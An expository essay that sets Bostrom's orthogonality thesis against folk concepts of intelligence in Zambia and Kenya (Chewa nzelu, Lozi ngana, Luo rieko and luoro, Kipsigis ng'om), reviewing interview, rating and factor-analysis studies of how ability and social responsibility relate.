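# Folk theories that join intelligence to responsibility, and the orthogonality thesis

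## What the orthogonality thesis and folk theories of intelligence each claim

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A machine much more intelligent than any human might therefore care about nothing that humans value. A folk theory of intelligence, which psychologists also call an implicit theory, is what ordinary people mean when they call someone intelligent. Psychologists have found people in Zambia, Kenya, China and Japan whose closest word for "intelligent" covers conduct as well as ability, so a person may also have to be responsible, respectful or modest to be called intelligent.

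One of these studies was of Chewa farming families in Katete, a rural district in eastern Zambia. In *Cultural Challenges for the Design of Schooling in the Urban Neighbourhoods*, the psychologist Robert Serpell (2007) describes how he and his colleagues interviewed the adults. They assembled some village children of about the same age and made sure that the adult knew each one by name. They then asked her to imagine that she was washing clothes by the stream with this group of girls, and that the place where she usually dried them was muddy. The interviewer asked, "Which of them would you send to search for another good place"? and then asked her to explain her choice. If she mentioned the girl's age or family, the interviewer pressed for a better reason, since the children were all of similar age and belonged to the village.

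The girl needs to recognize a good drying place, but she also needs to go where she was sent, look properly and come back. To make sense of such choices, Serpell examined words including *nzelu*, the nearest Chewa word to "intelligence". His 1993 book on the study, quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, describes the word's central meaning as "a conflation of cognitive alacrity with social responsibility", where "cognitive alacrity" means quickness of mind.

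In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial mind whose one fundamental goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. He also imagines minds that only want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks that such a mind could be superintelligent, and that a goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values. He treats ability and goals as independent, whereas the Chewa adult treats ability and responsibility as one quality. Whether these views actually conflict, as they appear to, depends on what each side means by its words.

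### Final goals and instrumental intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Suppose a woman takes a bookkeeping course to get a better job, wants the job to pay her son's school fees, and wants him to go to school so that he will have a good life. She has no further purpose in wanting him to have a good life, so it is one of her final goals. The course, the job and the schooling are means to it.

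Her instrumental intelligence is her skill in getting from one end of that chain to the other: predicting which employers will hire, planning her evenings, and choosing this course over a worse one. An embezzler could enrol in the same course and plan just as well. If the two are equally good at predicting, planning and choosing means, they are equally intelligent in Bostrom's sense, whatever anyone thinks of their purposes.

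Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where it means "at right angles". Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. "More or less" allows for a few empty spots, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. This version of the thesis is about which agents are possible. Later versions address how easily anyone could build them and which ones people are likely to build.

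Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at finding means to ends, because he thinks this sense bears most on what a system will do. He avoids the broader sense in which some philosophers use "rationality". He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore very intelligent in the narrow sense.

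### Implicit theories, explicit theories and mindsets

Bostrom stipulated a meaning for "intelligence", whereas psychologists who study implicit theories try to find out what people already mean by it. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, distinguishes implicit from explicit theories by their evidence. Scientists develop explicit theories and test them on how people perform at tasks that are supposed to require intelligence. For example, Charles Spearman's theory explains scores on mental tests by a general ability and abilities specific to each test. The evidence for an implicit theory is what people communicate about their own notion of intelligence.

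Spearman's theory is mistaken if minds do not work as he supposed, but a report that villagers count responsibility as part of intelligence can be accurate even if the villagers are wrong about the mind. The report is mistaken only if the villagers do not hold that view.

Here, "implicit theory" always means a view of what intelligence is. Psychologists also use the phrase for beliefs about whether a human attribute can change, as Dweck, Chiu and Hong (1995) do in *Implicit Theories and Their Role in Judgments and Reactions*. Someone with an "entity theory" thinks of intelligence as a fixed trait, and may explain a failed test by saying "I am dumb". Someone with an "incremental theory" thinks that intelligence can grow. This research became famous under the name "mindset", and Lüftenegger and Chen (2017), in *Conceptual Issues and Assessment of Implicit Theories*, found that authors also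 call these beliefs self-theories, lay theories, naive theories and worldviews, often without defining any of them. Such beliefs don't settle what intelligence consists of. Two people might agree that a child's intelligence is fixed at birth and still disagree about whether a clever liar has much of it.

### How researchers find an implicit theory

The most direct method is to ask people for a description. Sternberg asked 17 adult residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to list behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent person, and asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to do the same for their own fields. *Global minds* reports interviews in which researchers asked caregivers in places including Brazil, Ghana and Hong Kong what it means to be a smart child. Talking well came up at every site. Free listing initially keeps the researcher's own ideas out of the answers, but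 it may miss qualities that people take for granted and don't think to mention.

Rating deals with part of that problem. The researcher turns the listed behaviours into a questionnaire, and a new group of people rates how characteristic each one is of an intelligent person, though they can rate only the behaviours listed. Sternberg's New Haven raters scored 156 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 9. Agreement was high. When he split the raters in each of his groups into halves and compared them, the reliability of the ratings for intelligence, creativity and wisdom was between 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

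Researchers can also study the concept by having people judge particular individuals. Serpell, with his question about the muddy drying place, has adults judge children they have known for years. Sternberg had his subjects judge invented people, described in mock letters of recommendation, and found that their judgements followed the implicit theories revealed by the earlier lists and ratings. Judging real children is more natural, but using invented people lets a researcher make one of them brilliant and unreliable and see how that combination affects the judgement.

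That advantage matters because responsibility could enter into a concept of intelligence in two ways. In a fused concept, a person must be both able and responsible to count as intelligent, so the brilliant but unreliable man does not qualify. In a prototype concept, people are judged by how closely they resemble an imagined ideal. Sternberg's results fit the prototype account, which he takes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. If responsibility is one of the prototype's many features, the unreliable man resembles the ideal less closely but may still count as highly intelligent. Lists and average ratings would look much the same for either kind of concept.

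### Factor analysis

Several of the studies in later sections rest on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups in a large set of ratings. Suppose that 200 people rate four attributes for how well each fits an intelligent person: reasoning well, learning fast, keeping promises and helping neighbours. The researcher works out the correlation between each pair of attributes, a number that is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when there is no such tendency. Say that the correlations are these:

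| | Reasons well | Learns fast | Keeps promises | Helps neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons well | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns fast | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps promises | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Helps neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

People who gave high marks to reasoning well also tended to give high marks to learning fast, but these marks were unrelated to their marks for the other two attributes. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, underlie the ratings. Each attribute has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. If reasoning well and learning fast have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a first factor, the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 on a second factor give 0.63 for promises and neighbours. The two factors here are unrelated, so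 the model predicts 0 for the mixed pairs. With dozens of attributes, a computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. The researcher then decides how many factors to keep and what to call them, perhaps "cleverness" and "good conduct" here.

The factors show which attributes' ratings vary together, but only the average ratings show how much each attribute matters. If all 200 people had given "keeps promises" a 9, it would appear in no factor, because ratings that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Separate factors for cleverness and good conduct also don't settle whether the concept of intelligence fuses the two, since someone who insists on both can belong to a sample that yields two factors.

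Sternberg describes a 1981 study that he and three colleagues carried out in the United States. Laypeople's ratings of intelligent behaviour gave three factors, which the researchers named practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included items such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. So the American idea of intelligence has a social side too. Cultures don't divide simply into those that count only brainpower and those that count character, although admitting a mistake is quite different from being a child whom an adult can trust with a job.

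### Social responsibility, moral responsibility and good goals

"Responsibility" needs to be defined as carefully as "intelligence". The African studies measured social responsibility, which means being attentive, trustworthy and cooperative in tasks that other people depend on. In philosophy the word more often means moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains as standing in the right relation to one's actions to be accountable for them, and so open to praise or blame. People generally think very young children lack moral responsibility, so a small girl may be the most dependable child in her village and still be too young to blame seriously when something goes wrong. A grown man who neglects all his duties lacks social responsibility but is fully to blame for neglecting them.

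The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes four senses of the word. The closest to social responsibility is responsibility as a virtue, the quality of a person on whom others can rely. The match is imperfect because, according to the article, English speakers do not usually call a merely dutiful child responsible, since such a child obeys without judging for himself what he ought to do. The Chewa errand involves both obedience and judgment, because the girl does as the adult tells her and then has to choose the place on her own.

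Neither kind of responsibility amounts to having good final goals. Suppose a servant who carries parcels for a bad master is punctual, listens carefully, and never loses anything. If he neither knows nor has reason to suspect that the parcels help the master ruin people, he is responsible only in the social sense, because others can depend on him but he is hardly to blame for the ruin. If he knows, he is also to blame, and his reliability makes matters worse. His dependability doesn't make the purpose he serves good in either case.

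Dependable behaviour is also weak evidence of an agent's final goals. The clothes dry whether the girl at the stream wants to help or to avoid a scolding. Bostrom points out that an agent can miss good bargains if others do not trust it to keep its side, which gives agents with many different goals a reason to be trustworthy. A paperclip maker that needed steel from human suppliers might pay every bill on time.

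A finding that the Chewa count social responsibility as part of intelligence does not yet contradict Bostrom, whose thesis is about final goals. If a Chewa adult declined to apply the word *nzelu* to a machine whose final goal is making paperclips, Bostrom could give up the word "intelligence" and still claim that a highly capable machine could have that goal. Yet people who have watched one another's children grow up over many generations may have noticed something true about how ability and conduct are related, and the meaning of their word may reflect it. Can we learn from people's concepts of intelligence whether capability and goals can vary independently?

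## The Chewa concept of nzelu

That depends partly on whether *nzelu* is a fused concept, so that a quick-witted but unreliable girl would not have it, or more like a prototype, and so fairly close to the English word. Most of the evidence comes from the study in which adults in Katete chose a girl to find a dry place for the washing.

### Why Serpell asked about errands

Serpell traced the lives of 50 village children over fourteen years. He wanted to know what the adults around them valued in a child before school became a consideration, and he worried that the way he asked would push the adults towards naming the qualities valued at school.

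Whoever writes an intelligence test has already decided which behaviour counts as intelligent, so Serpell could not have learned from the children's scores whether their parents agreed. A questionnaire with a fixed list of traits would have had the same fault to a lesser degree. Even an open interview could have influenced the answers, because the interviewers were teachers from the national university and a local primary school, and a farmer talking to a teacher may suppose that the right answer has to do with reading and sums. The interviewers therefore began by saying that every society has its own views on how to raise children, and that they had come to learn the Chewa ones.

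Serpell explains the rest of the method with a drawing of two people who look at the same landscape from different places. Both can see a child walking towards a fire close by and a mountain on the horizon. In between are a house and a tree. One observer can see a sack leaning against the tree but can't tell where the path goes, while the other can see the path but not the sack. To understand each other about the middle of the scene, they have to start from what they both see. In Katete, the researchers and the villagers could both point to the actual children, and both took it for granted that adults may give children jobs to do. The researchers didn't know which qualities a Chewa adult looks for when handing out the jobs. Researchers, teachers and parents who knew village life made up the situations together, and the researchers learned the qualities from the reasons adults gave for their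 choices.

A weakness of the method is that anyone choosing a child for an errand will consider which child is reliable. A parent in New Haven would do the same, without meaning that reliability is part of intelligence. So the errands alone aren't enough to establish that responsibility is part of *nzelu*. But the interviewers also asked *Wanzelu ndani?*, "Who has *nzelu*?" According to Hunger for Culture, parents who ranked the children on *nzelu* itself used much the same standards: whether an adult could send the child on a challenging task, and whether the child was trustworthy, attentive and cooperative. This is better evidence, though it comes from adults in a few villages in one district, judging children they knew. They may judge one another by different standards, and Chewa people in the cities may use different standards altogether.

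### The parts of nzelu

In his 1993 book, quoted in Hunger for Culture, Serpell gives *nzelu* three dimensions, which correspond roughly to wisdom, cleverness and responsibility in English. His French equivalents are *sagesse*, *débrouillardise* (the knack of managing in difficult situations) and *serviabilité* (a readiness to help people). The Chewa term for cleverness is *-chenjela*, and the term for responsibility is *-tumikila*. The hyphen shows where a prefix goes, such as *ku-* ("to").

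*-Tumikila* has two sides: attentiveness or obedience (*-mva* and *-mvela*), and trustworthiness or cooperativeness (*-khulupilika* or *-mvana*). *-Mva* is the ordinary verb for hearing, and English parents also connect hearing with obedience when they complain that a child "doesn't listen". A child could have either side without the other. For example, he may listen carefully to his instructions but spend the change on sweets, or he may be loyal and helpful but bring the wrong thing back from the market because he wasn't paying attention.

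The word is also directly linked to errands. The Chewa verb *-tumikila*, which means "to serve" in everyday speech, comes from *-tuma*, "to send someone". A person with this quality is, at root, someone others can send. That is narrower than the English "responsible", which also fits people who take charge of things nobody asked them to do.

The philosophers Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi focus on wisdom, the remaining dimension, in *Chewa Cultural Ideals and System of Thought as determined from proverbs*. They spell the word *nzeru*, since Chewa speakers treat "l" and "r" as variants of a single sound. Chewa has a verb for knowing, *kudziwa*, but no noun derived from it, and *nzeru* seems to mean both "knowledge" and "wisdom". Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi wondered whether Chewa speakers distinguish the two. They studied proverbs instead of interviewing wise men because they saw no good way to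 tell who was genuinely wise.

One proverb compares elders to rivers where people put out fires, meaning that they have solutions to most problems. According to another, a mother dog never digs in an empty hole. The Chewa eat mice, and an experienced dog hunting them sniffs before it digs, whereas a young one digs anywhere. Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi conclude that knowledge, for the Chewa, is accumulated experience that serves some practical purpose. All elders have such experience, but only some have wisdom, the sound judgement that can come from reflecting on it.

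This account leaves out a point central to Serpell's, that part of good conduct belongs to *nzelu* itself. Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi sort Chewa ideals into those about knowledge and those about conduct. They say the two kinds overlap, but that knowledge comes first because what people know affects how they behave. On this view, good conduct follows from *nzeru*. The disagreement may come from the people each of them studied. The proverbs are largely about elders, who have had decades to become wise. A girl of eight hasn't, but an adult who wants to know how sensible she is can at least find out whether she listens and comes back. Translation may also have caused some of the difference, since in both cases scholars chose the English words. Serpell himself warns against treating *nzelu* as equivalent to "intelligence".

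Some psychologists have replied that no new concept is needed. In their view, Chewa adults value both intelligence and cooperation in children and happen to use one word for both. Serpell (1990), in *The Quarterly Newsletter of the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition*, compares these psychologists to an English speaker who hears Hokkien, a Chinese language, and remarks on its sing-song quality. In Hokkien, a change of pitch can turn one word into another, but the English speaker takes it for a manner of speaking because pitch doesn't distinguish words in English. Similarly, a Western psychologist notices that the Chewa care about cooperation but treats it as a separate, or "orthogonal", dimension, as Western theories do. Serpell thinks that a definition of intelligence without the social part, which some might call "refined", may be "impoverished" for the Chewa, and that a psychology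 suited to them needs "a theory of nzelu, not a theory of intelligence".

He is right about the word, because Chewa usage settles what *nzelu* means. A psychologist who drops the social part is no longer talking about *nzelu*. But his argument doesn't show that cleverness and cooperation go together in actual children, just as the definition of "bachelor" as an unmarried man doesn't show that men tend to stay single.

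### Adults' judgements, test scores and schooling

If *nzelu* includes responsibility and intelligence tests don't measure responsibility, adults' judgements of children should agree only loosely with the children's test scores. Serpell mentions such a mismatch between Western-type tests and the assessments of rural Chewa adults. Experienced researchers asked him in response whether parents in that community ever compare one person's abilities with another's, and he was tempted to answer "yes, of course".

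Ngenda later tested children aged four to six in another part of Zambia, the Copperbelt Province. Some attended a preschool in town, and the others lived in a rural community without one. They took the *Panga Munthu* ("make a person") test, in which a child models a person in clay and scores up to 25 points for detail. Many African children play with clay, including those who have hardly ever held a pencil. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

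Ngenda also asked adults to rate the children's intelligence. In town, the preschool teacher's ratings of 60 children correlated with their scores at 0.75. In the country, parents' ratings correlated with the scores at 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that about 56 per cent of the variation in scores went along with variation in the teacher's ratings, and about 4 per cent with variation in the parents' ratings.

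The figures fit two explanations. The teacher may have had in mind roughly what the test measures, while the parents had in mind something wider that included responsibility. Or the parents may have applied different standards from one another. The teacher was comparing 60 children, whereas each parent was rating their own child. One mother's "very intelligent" may be another's "about average", and such differences would weaken the correlation even if every parent meant exactly what the teacher meant. The comparison would have been fairer if one adult who knew all the rural children had rated them, as adults did in Katete.

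The teacher's ratings also correlated with scores on two other tasks Ngenda gave the children, modelling a dog (0.54) and naming parts of the body (0.55), so they weren't simply a copy of the clay scores either. The rural children were better than the town children at naming parts of the body, but they answered in their mother tongue, while the town children had to answer in English, the language of their preschool. A child's score can thus depend on the conditions of the test as well as on ability.

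School progress is an even less direct measure. In the 1980s most children in the Katete community failed to qualify for a secondary-school place, and most of those who failed blamed themselves, saying they lacked *nzelu*. Simatende's (2013) *The Concept of Intelligence Among the Lozi People of Zambia's Western Province* describes two of the papers Zambia uses to select pupils at this stage. Children have to continue a series of letters or numbers, find the odd one out, and complete analogies such as "A man is to a woman as a hen is to…". An examiner could not tell from the answers whether a child was good at errands. Some of the pupils who decided they had no *nzelu* may have been the ones their neighbours would have sent to look for the drying place.

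Success at school also depended on more than ability. Teachers taught in English, which none of the children spoke at home, and social pressures kept many girls from going beyond the seventh grade. Children who did well had to leave. Serpell (2021), in *Culture-Sensitive Communication in Applied Developmental Research*, argues that schooling in Zambia in many ways defines success as extracting a child from her community. Hunger for Culture reports that villagers in Katete said a child who left in this way had become a *muzungu*, a white person. A family with a clever and dependable daughter might well have preferred to keep her. So if the children whom adults rated highly did not go furthest at school, that would not show that the adults had misjudged them.

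### Whether a clever but irresponsible person has nzelu

Chewa speakers can easily describe someone as clever but irresponsible. Serpell reports in his 1993 book that they draw on the contrast between *-chenjela* and *-tumikila* both in conversation and in literature. An old saying from near Zomba, in what is now Malawi, illustrates one use of *-chenjela*. Speakers of Mang'anja, a close relative of Chewa, would say *Kalulu chenjera!*, "Hare, be clever!", to warn a companion that someone was after them. The cleverness the hare needs is the kind that helps it escape capture, which benefits only the hare. Any argument from the Chewa concept against the orthogonality thesis must therefore allow that the Chewa recognize cleverness without responsibility.

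It is harder to say whether they would withhold the word *nzelu* from such a person. After describing the contrast, Serpell writes that "the full meaning of nzelu seems to embrace both of them". If only the full meaning includes both, a clever rogue might still have *nzelu* in a lesser sense. English speakers similarly call a surgeon a good doctor for his skill with a knife, then add that a really good doctor would have visited the patient afterwards. But Serpell uses the word "conflation" a sentence later, which suggests the opposite, because if *nzelu* joins the two qualities completely, someone with only one of them doesn't have it.

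Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi come closer to describing a case in which people withhold the word. They report that Chewa speakers say of some people that they know how to do certain things but are not wise. But such a person lacks sound judgement about how to live, which isn't the same as *-tumikila*. He may be foolish but dependable. Their definition of wisdom covers the ends of life as well as the means, so someone who skilfully pursued worthless things would presumably not count as wise. However, they took this definition from another author and did not derive it from the proverbs.

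When the pupils who failed their exams said they lacked *nzelu*, they weren't accusing themselves of disobedience, but this doesn't show that *nzelu* can mean cleverness alone. If *nzelu* requires both cleverness and responsibility, a pupil who thinks he lacks cleverness has to conclude that he lacks *nzelu*, however helpful he is at home. A better test would be a pupil who passed easily but whom nobody in the village trusted. If people said that he had plenty of *nzelu*, responsibility would not be a requirement, at least when they were talking about school.

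The evidence from the hare is also inconclusive. In another proverb the hare stuck to the words it had uttered at the beginning, and Chewa speakers use this to stop someone from taking back what he has said. So the hare, which uses its cleverness to save itself, can also be an example of standing by one's word. Proverbs are hard to use as evidence in any case. Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi quote a critic, O'Donohue, who complained that proverbs contradict one another and often amount to cynical advice on how to cheat. A proverb praising a cheat would show that some people once enjoyed his cunning, but not that they thought he had *nzelu*.

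The reading that fits best is that a person needs both qualities to have *nzelu* in full, and that someone with only one may have it in part. The evidence for this is thin, because an adult can choose a child for an errand without saying anything about the *nzelu* of the others. An interviewer could have learned more by asking whether a child whom everyone considered quick but nobody trusted had *nzelu*. Even that answer might not apply to adults, since someone who thinks an unreliable boy has little *nzelu* so far, and will gain more as he grows up, might judge a grown swindler quite differently.

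### Ngana among the Lozi

Simatende asked more directly about *ngana*, the nearest Lozi word to "intelligence". He interviewed 55 Lozi people on the flood plains of the Zambezi, at the other end of the country from Katete. They were three *indunas* (members of the royal court), 17 other men, 26 women and nine young people. He asked them in Lozi "what kind of a person is an ideally intelligent person", a question he adapted from the American research of Sternberg and his colleagues. The question doesn't mention errands, so it avoids the weakness of the Katete method.

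Informants brought up errands anyway. One imagined a parent who is leaving for the town of Mongu and tells a child to cook relish and maize porridge. If the food is ready when the parent returns, the parent praises the child as intelligent. The Lozi term for being reliable when sent on errands is *ku lumeha*, which looks like a close match for *-tumikila*. Other informants described an intelligent child as one who greets visitors properly and takes a returning parent's load, or who listens to advice and obeys the rules. Several also valued initiative, which goes beyond reliability on errands. One woman said an intelligent girl fetches water and sweeps the yard before anyone tells her to.

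Ability was equally prominent in the answers. Informants named *butali* (cleverness) and *zibo* (knowledge), and more than one praised *bunangu*, quickness to grasp things. Writers on African concepts of intelligence often stress depth and social skill at the expense of speed, so these answers are a useful corrective. An *induna* named Tungulu gave an example that shows skill and close observation but not responsibility. Tungulu said that an intelligent child can look at something new and puzzling and copy it, as when children build realistic cars out of wire.

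The Lozi also distinguish *ngana tanu*, the intelligence a person is born with, from *ngana takuwanina*, which people acquire from books and from living with others. One young woman divided acquired intelligence into two kinds. She said school intelligence is knowing that you have to study and remember things until the exam, and village intelligence is doing the work that keeps you alive. These distinctions make it unlikely that every informant was trying to state a single strict definition of *ngana*.

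There are reasons to discount some of the answers about good behaviour. Simatende asked for the ideal, and a few people may have described the ideal child in general. He is also a Catholic priest, and he met many of his informants at Lealui, the seat of the Lozi king, when they had gathered for a Sunday service. He worried that they would tell him what they thought a priest wanted to hear, and he asked additional questions to discourage this. Serpell supervised the research, so it isn't a fully independent check on the Katete findings. Still, informants who were only trying to please a priest would have had little reason to mention wire cars.

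Lubasi, an elder of Nakasheke village, came close to describing the clever rogue. He said that when children play at being a village, they assign parts by how much *ngana tanu* each child has. The child with plenty is the headman, and the one with less is the fox, who behaves like a thief and sometimes forces the others to fight. Lubasi credited the fox with less intelligence, but still some, and mentioned only the harm it does. That would fit a concept in which bad conduct counts against a person's intelligence without ruling it out. But stealing well takes some cunning, and Lubasi didn't say whether the fox was otherwise clever.

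## Kenyan concepts of intelligence: the Luo and the Kipsigis

A researcher could settle what Lubasi left open by having people judge the same children separately for cleverness and for conduct, then checking whether the two judgements correlate. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, did nearly this in a village of the Luo, a Dholuo-speaking people near Lake Victoria in western Kenya. They also compared the judgements with the children's ability test scores and school results.

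### The four Luo words

Oppong (2020) searched for studies of African ideas of intelligence published since 1990 in which the researchers had not imposed their own theory. In *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, he reports that only three met his criteria: the Chewa study, the Luo study and one of Ewe speakers in Togo. According to Oppong, the Luo team began with in-depth interviews with 14 children and 13 adults. They then held two rounds of looser interviews, with 28 adults and then 23 others, and identified four words.

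*Rieko* has the widest range of meaning, with English translations that include intelligence, knowledge, skill, competence and even power. *Luoro* covers respect and care for other people, obedience, diligence and readiness to share. *Paro* is the thinking that goes into both solving a problem and looking after someone. *Winjo* is the ability to take in what people are saying or what is going on at the time.

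Grigorenko and her colleagues used a story, which Oppong quotes, to show how the words fit together. A boy wakes up and realizes there is no food in the house where he lives with his grandmother and several other children. He cuts firewood in the bush, burns it to make charcoal, sells the charcoal in a nearby town at a good profit and takes all the money home to his grandmother. He shows *paro* in realizing there is a problem, *winjo* in working out what to do, *rieko* in the skill that earns the money, and *luoro* in his consideration for the family.

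If the boy had kept the money, his *rieko* would be the same, because he would have spotted the problem, made the charcoal and bargained with the buyers just as well. He would lack *luoro*, and perhaps also the part of *paro* that concerns other people. A Luo speaker can therefore use the four words to say exactly what is wrong with a capable but selfish boy.

Scholars disagree on some of the translations. Mpofu, Ntinda and Oakland (2012), in *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, define *winjo* as proper deference to adults, the elderly and people in authority, and *paro* as creativity and persistence. The two accounts of *winjo* overlap because it is an everyday verb for hearing, like the Chewa *-mva*, and a child who listens to his grandmother and acts on what she says has both understood her and deferred to her.

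*Rieko* can mean intelligence as a whole or one part of it. Oppong reads *nzelu* the same way, as both intelligence and the wisdom within it. Luo speakers also distinguish kinds of *rieko*. Mpofu and colleagues mention school *rieko*, which is ability at schoolwork, and *rieko mzungu*, which is competence with white people's technology. Someone who can repair a radio may have plenty of *rieko mzungu* but little school *rieko*.

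### Two dimensions in the ratings

The researchers then collected ratings of 86 children, 43 boys and 43 girls, from other children, from their teachers, and from adults in the community who knew at least three of them. The ratings were hard to compare because few raters knew every child. An adult who knew only helpful children, for example, might rate each of them more harshly than a neighbour who knew a mixed group. The numbered scales that psychologists usually give to raters also didn't suit the village. Grigorenko and colleagues devised a new method of analysis to deal with both problems.

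Their factor analysis produced two factors, which they named cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. *Rieko* and *paro* belong to the first, *luoro* and *winjo* to the second. The Luo raters scored real children, so these factors describe how the children differ, at least as judged by people who know them, whereas Sternberg's American factors describe people's idea of an intelligent person.

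If the villagers had thought of cleverness and consideration as one quality, children rated high on *rieko* would also have been rated high on *luoro*, and a single factor would have been enough to explain the ratings. Two factors appeared despite the halo effect, in which raters tend to give a child they like high marks on everything, pushing the ratings towards a single factor.

*Rieko* correlated with scores on conventional Western ability tests and with achievement in English and mathematics, but *paro*, *luoro* and *winjo* did not. Of the two factors, only cognitive competence correlated with these measures. A child's reputation for respect, obedience and sharing had no detectable correlation with her test scores.

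A study with a sample of 86 could easily miss a weak link between *luoro* and test scores, because a correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The result for *rieko* may also be less impressive than it sounds. According to Mpofu and colleagues, only school *rieko* was related to achievement at school. Teachers know their pupils' marks, and children know which classmates can answer the questions, so the raters may partly have been reporting who did well at school rather than independently recognizing the ability that the tests measure. But Mpofu and colleagues go too far the other way when they later write that intelligence among the Luo was unrelated to school achievement, since school *rieko* was related to it.

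Luo speakers count respect and care for others as part of intelligence, as Chewa speakers do in their concept of *nzelu*. Yet when they judge children they know, they do not always rate the same children as able and considerate. So people can include good conduct in what they call intelligence without believing that ability brings good conduct with it. This finding is more useful than anything in the Chewa or Lozi evidence for the question of whether capability and goals can vary independently. Anyone who argues from such a vocabulary that a very capable mind would also be a good one needs some further reason.

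Still, two qualities that people can measure separately may be related, as height and weight are. Statisticians call two factors orthogonal when the correlation between them is zero, and the Luo factors need not be orthogonal in this sense, even though one correlates with test scores and the other doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that cognitive competence correlates with test scores at 0.5 and social-emotional competence at exactly 0. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, so cognitive competence shares a quarter of its variation with test scores. Social-emotional competence has no connection with that quarter, but it could share all of the other three quarters. The correlation between the two factors could then be as high as the square root of 0.75, which is about 0.87.

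Even a correlation that high leaves exceptions. If both qualities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.87, about one in six of the children in the more able half will be in the less considerate half, or about 7 of the 43 in a group of 86. At a correlation of 0.5, it is one in three, or about 14 of the 43. A Luo parent could therefore be right both to expect most bright children to be considerate and to have separate words for the two qualities.

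*Luoro* is also a matter of conduct, which, as with the girl at the stream, is weak evidence of a child's final goals.

### Knowledge of medicines in Usenge

*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports a second study, which involved seven of the eight researchers from the Luo study. The researchers wanted to know whether the ability that schools and intelligence tests reward is distinct from the practical ability people need in daily life. They tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya, where most children have a parasitic infection at any given time and people treat illness with herbs.

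Children there learn a good deal about these medicines without formal lessons. In *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, Sternberg (2002) names the village as Usenge, near Kisumu, and says the children use this knowledge about once a week to treat themselves or others. The researchers tested whether the children could identify the medicines, where each comes from, what it is for and how much to take. Mpofu and colleagues describe 22 short stories about someone falling ill, after which the child had to name the illness and the right herbal treatment.

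The children also took three conventional tests. One was Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, which tests abstract reasoning by having the child pick the piece that completes a pattern. The other two tested vocabulary, one in English, the language of the schools, and one in Dholuo, the language children speak at home.

Sternberg and his colleagues expected knowledge of medicines to be unrelated to the conventional scores. They were right about abstract reasoning, but were surprised to find a significant negative correlation with vocabulary, meaning that children who knew more about medicines tended to know fewer words. In general, the links with academic measures were still either trivial or negative after the researchers allowed for the families' social and economic position. This counts against the simplest explanation, that poorer families both depend more on herbs and have children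 who do worse at school.

Mpofu and colleagues put the medicine test's internal consistency, a measure of how well the parts of a test agree with one another, at only 0.60. Low consistency shrinks correlations towards zero, so a true correlation of 0.3 would come out at about 0.23, even if the other test were flawless. The medicine test might therefore have been too crude to detect a weak correlation with abstract reasoning. But low consistency doesn't turn a positive correlation negative, so it can't account for the negative result.

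Sternberg's own explanation, based on the observations of two anthropologists in the team, is about how families want their children to spend their time. Most children in the village leave school before finishing, and most will go on to farm or do other work that makes little use of schooling. Many families therefore put more effort into teaching them what they will need at home. Children who spend more time learning about herbs have less time for schoolwork, and vice versa.

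This test may have measured knowledge and not intelligence, in which case the study found only that children who spend their time on one subject know less about another. Sternberg accepts that it may look like an achievement test, but argues that every intelligence test, including tests of abstract reasoning, measures some kind of expertise that a person has been developing. Luo speakers might agree with him, since *rieko* covers both knowledge and skill.

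On either view, the study shows that one kind of competence can be high where another is low. It has no bearing on whether competence and goals can vary independently, because it compared abilities only with other abilities. The children had to say which herb treats an illness, but not whether they would get up at night to give it to a sick brother. Sternberg's explanation even suggests that the children who studied herbs and those who studied English had much the same goal, a decent living, and differed in what Bostrom would call their means.

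### Ng'om in Kokwet

The Kipsigis, another people of western Kenya, have a word closer in meaning to *nzelu* than any of the four Luo words. Charles Super and Sara Harkness studied it in the 1970s in Kokwet, a farming community. Super and Harkness (1986) report in *The Developmental Niche* that children of six or seven spent about half of their time on chores such as herding cows and fetching water, and that a sister of about seven often looked after the baby. Mothers therefore had many chances to learn which children they could depend on.

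The Kipsigis describe some children as *ng'om*, a word that Super and Harkness translate as "intelligent" but that has a strong element of responsibility. One mother said that a girl who is *ng'om* sweeps the house after a meal because she knows it needs doing, then washes the dishes and takes good care of the baby, while another girl might go out to play and leave the baby crying. A boy who is *ng'om* takes the cows to the river without being told, keeps the calves apart from them and mends the thorn fence when it breaks, while another boy plays and lets the cows eat the maize.

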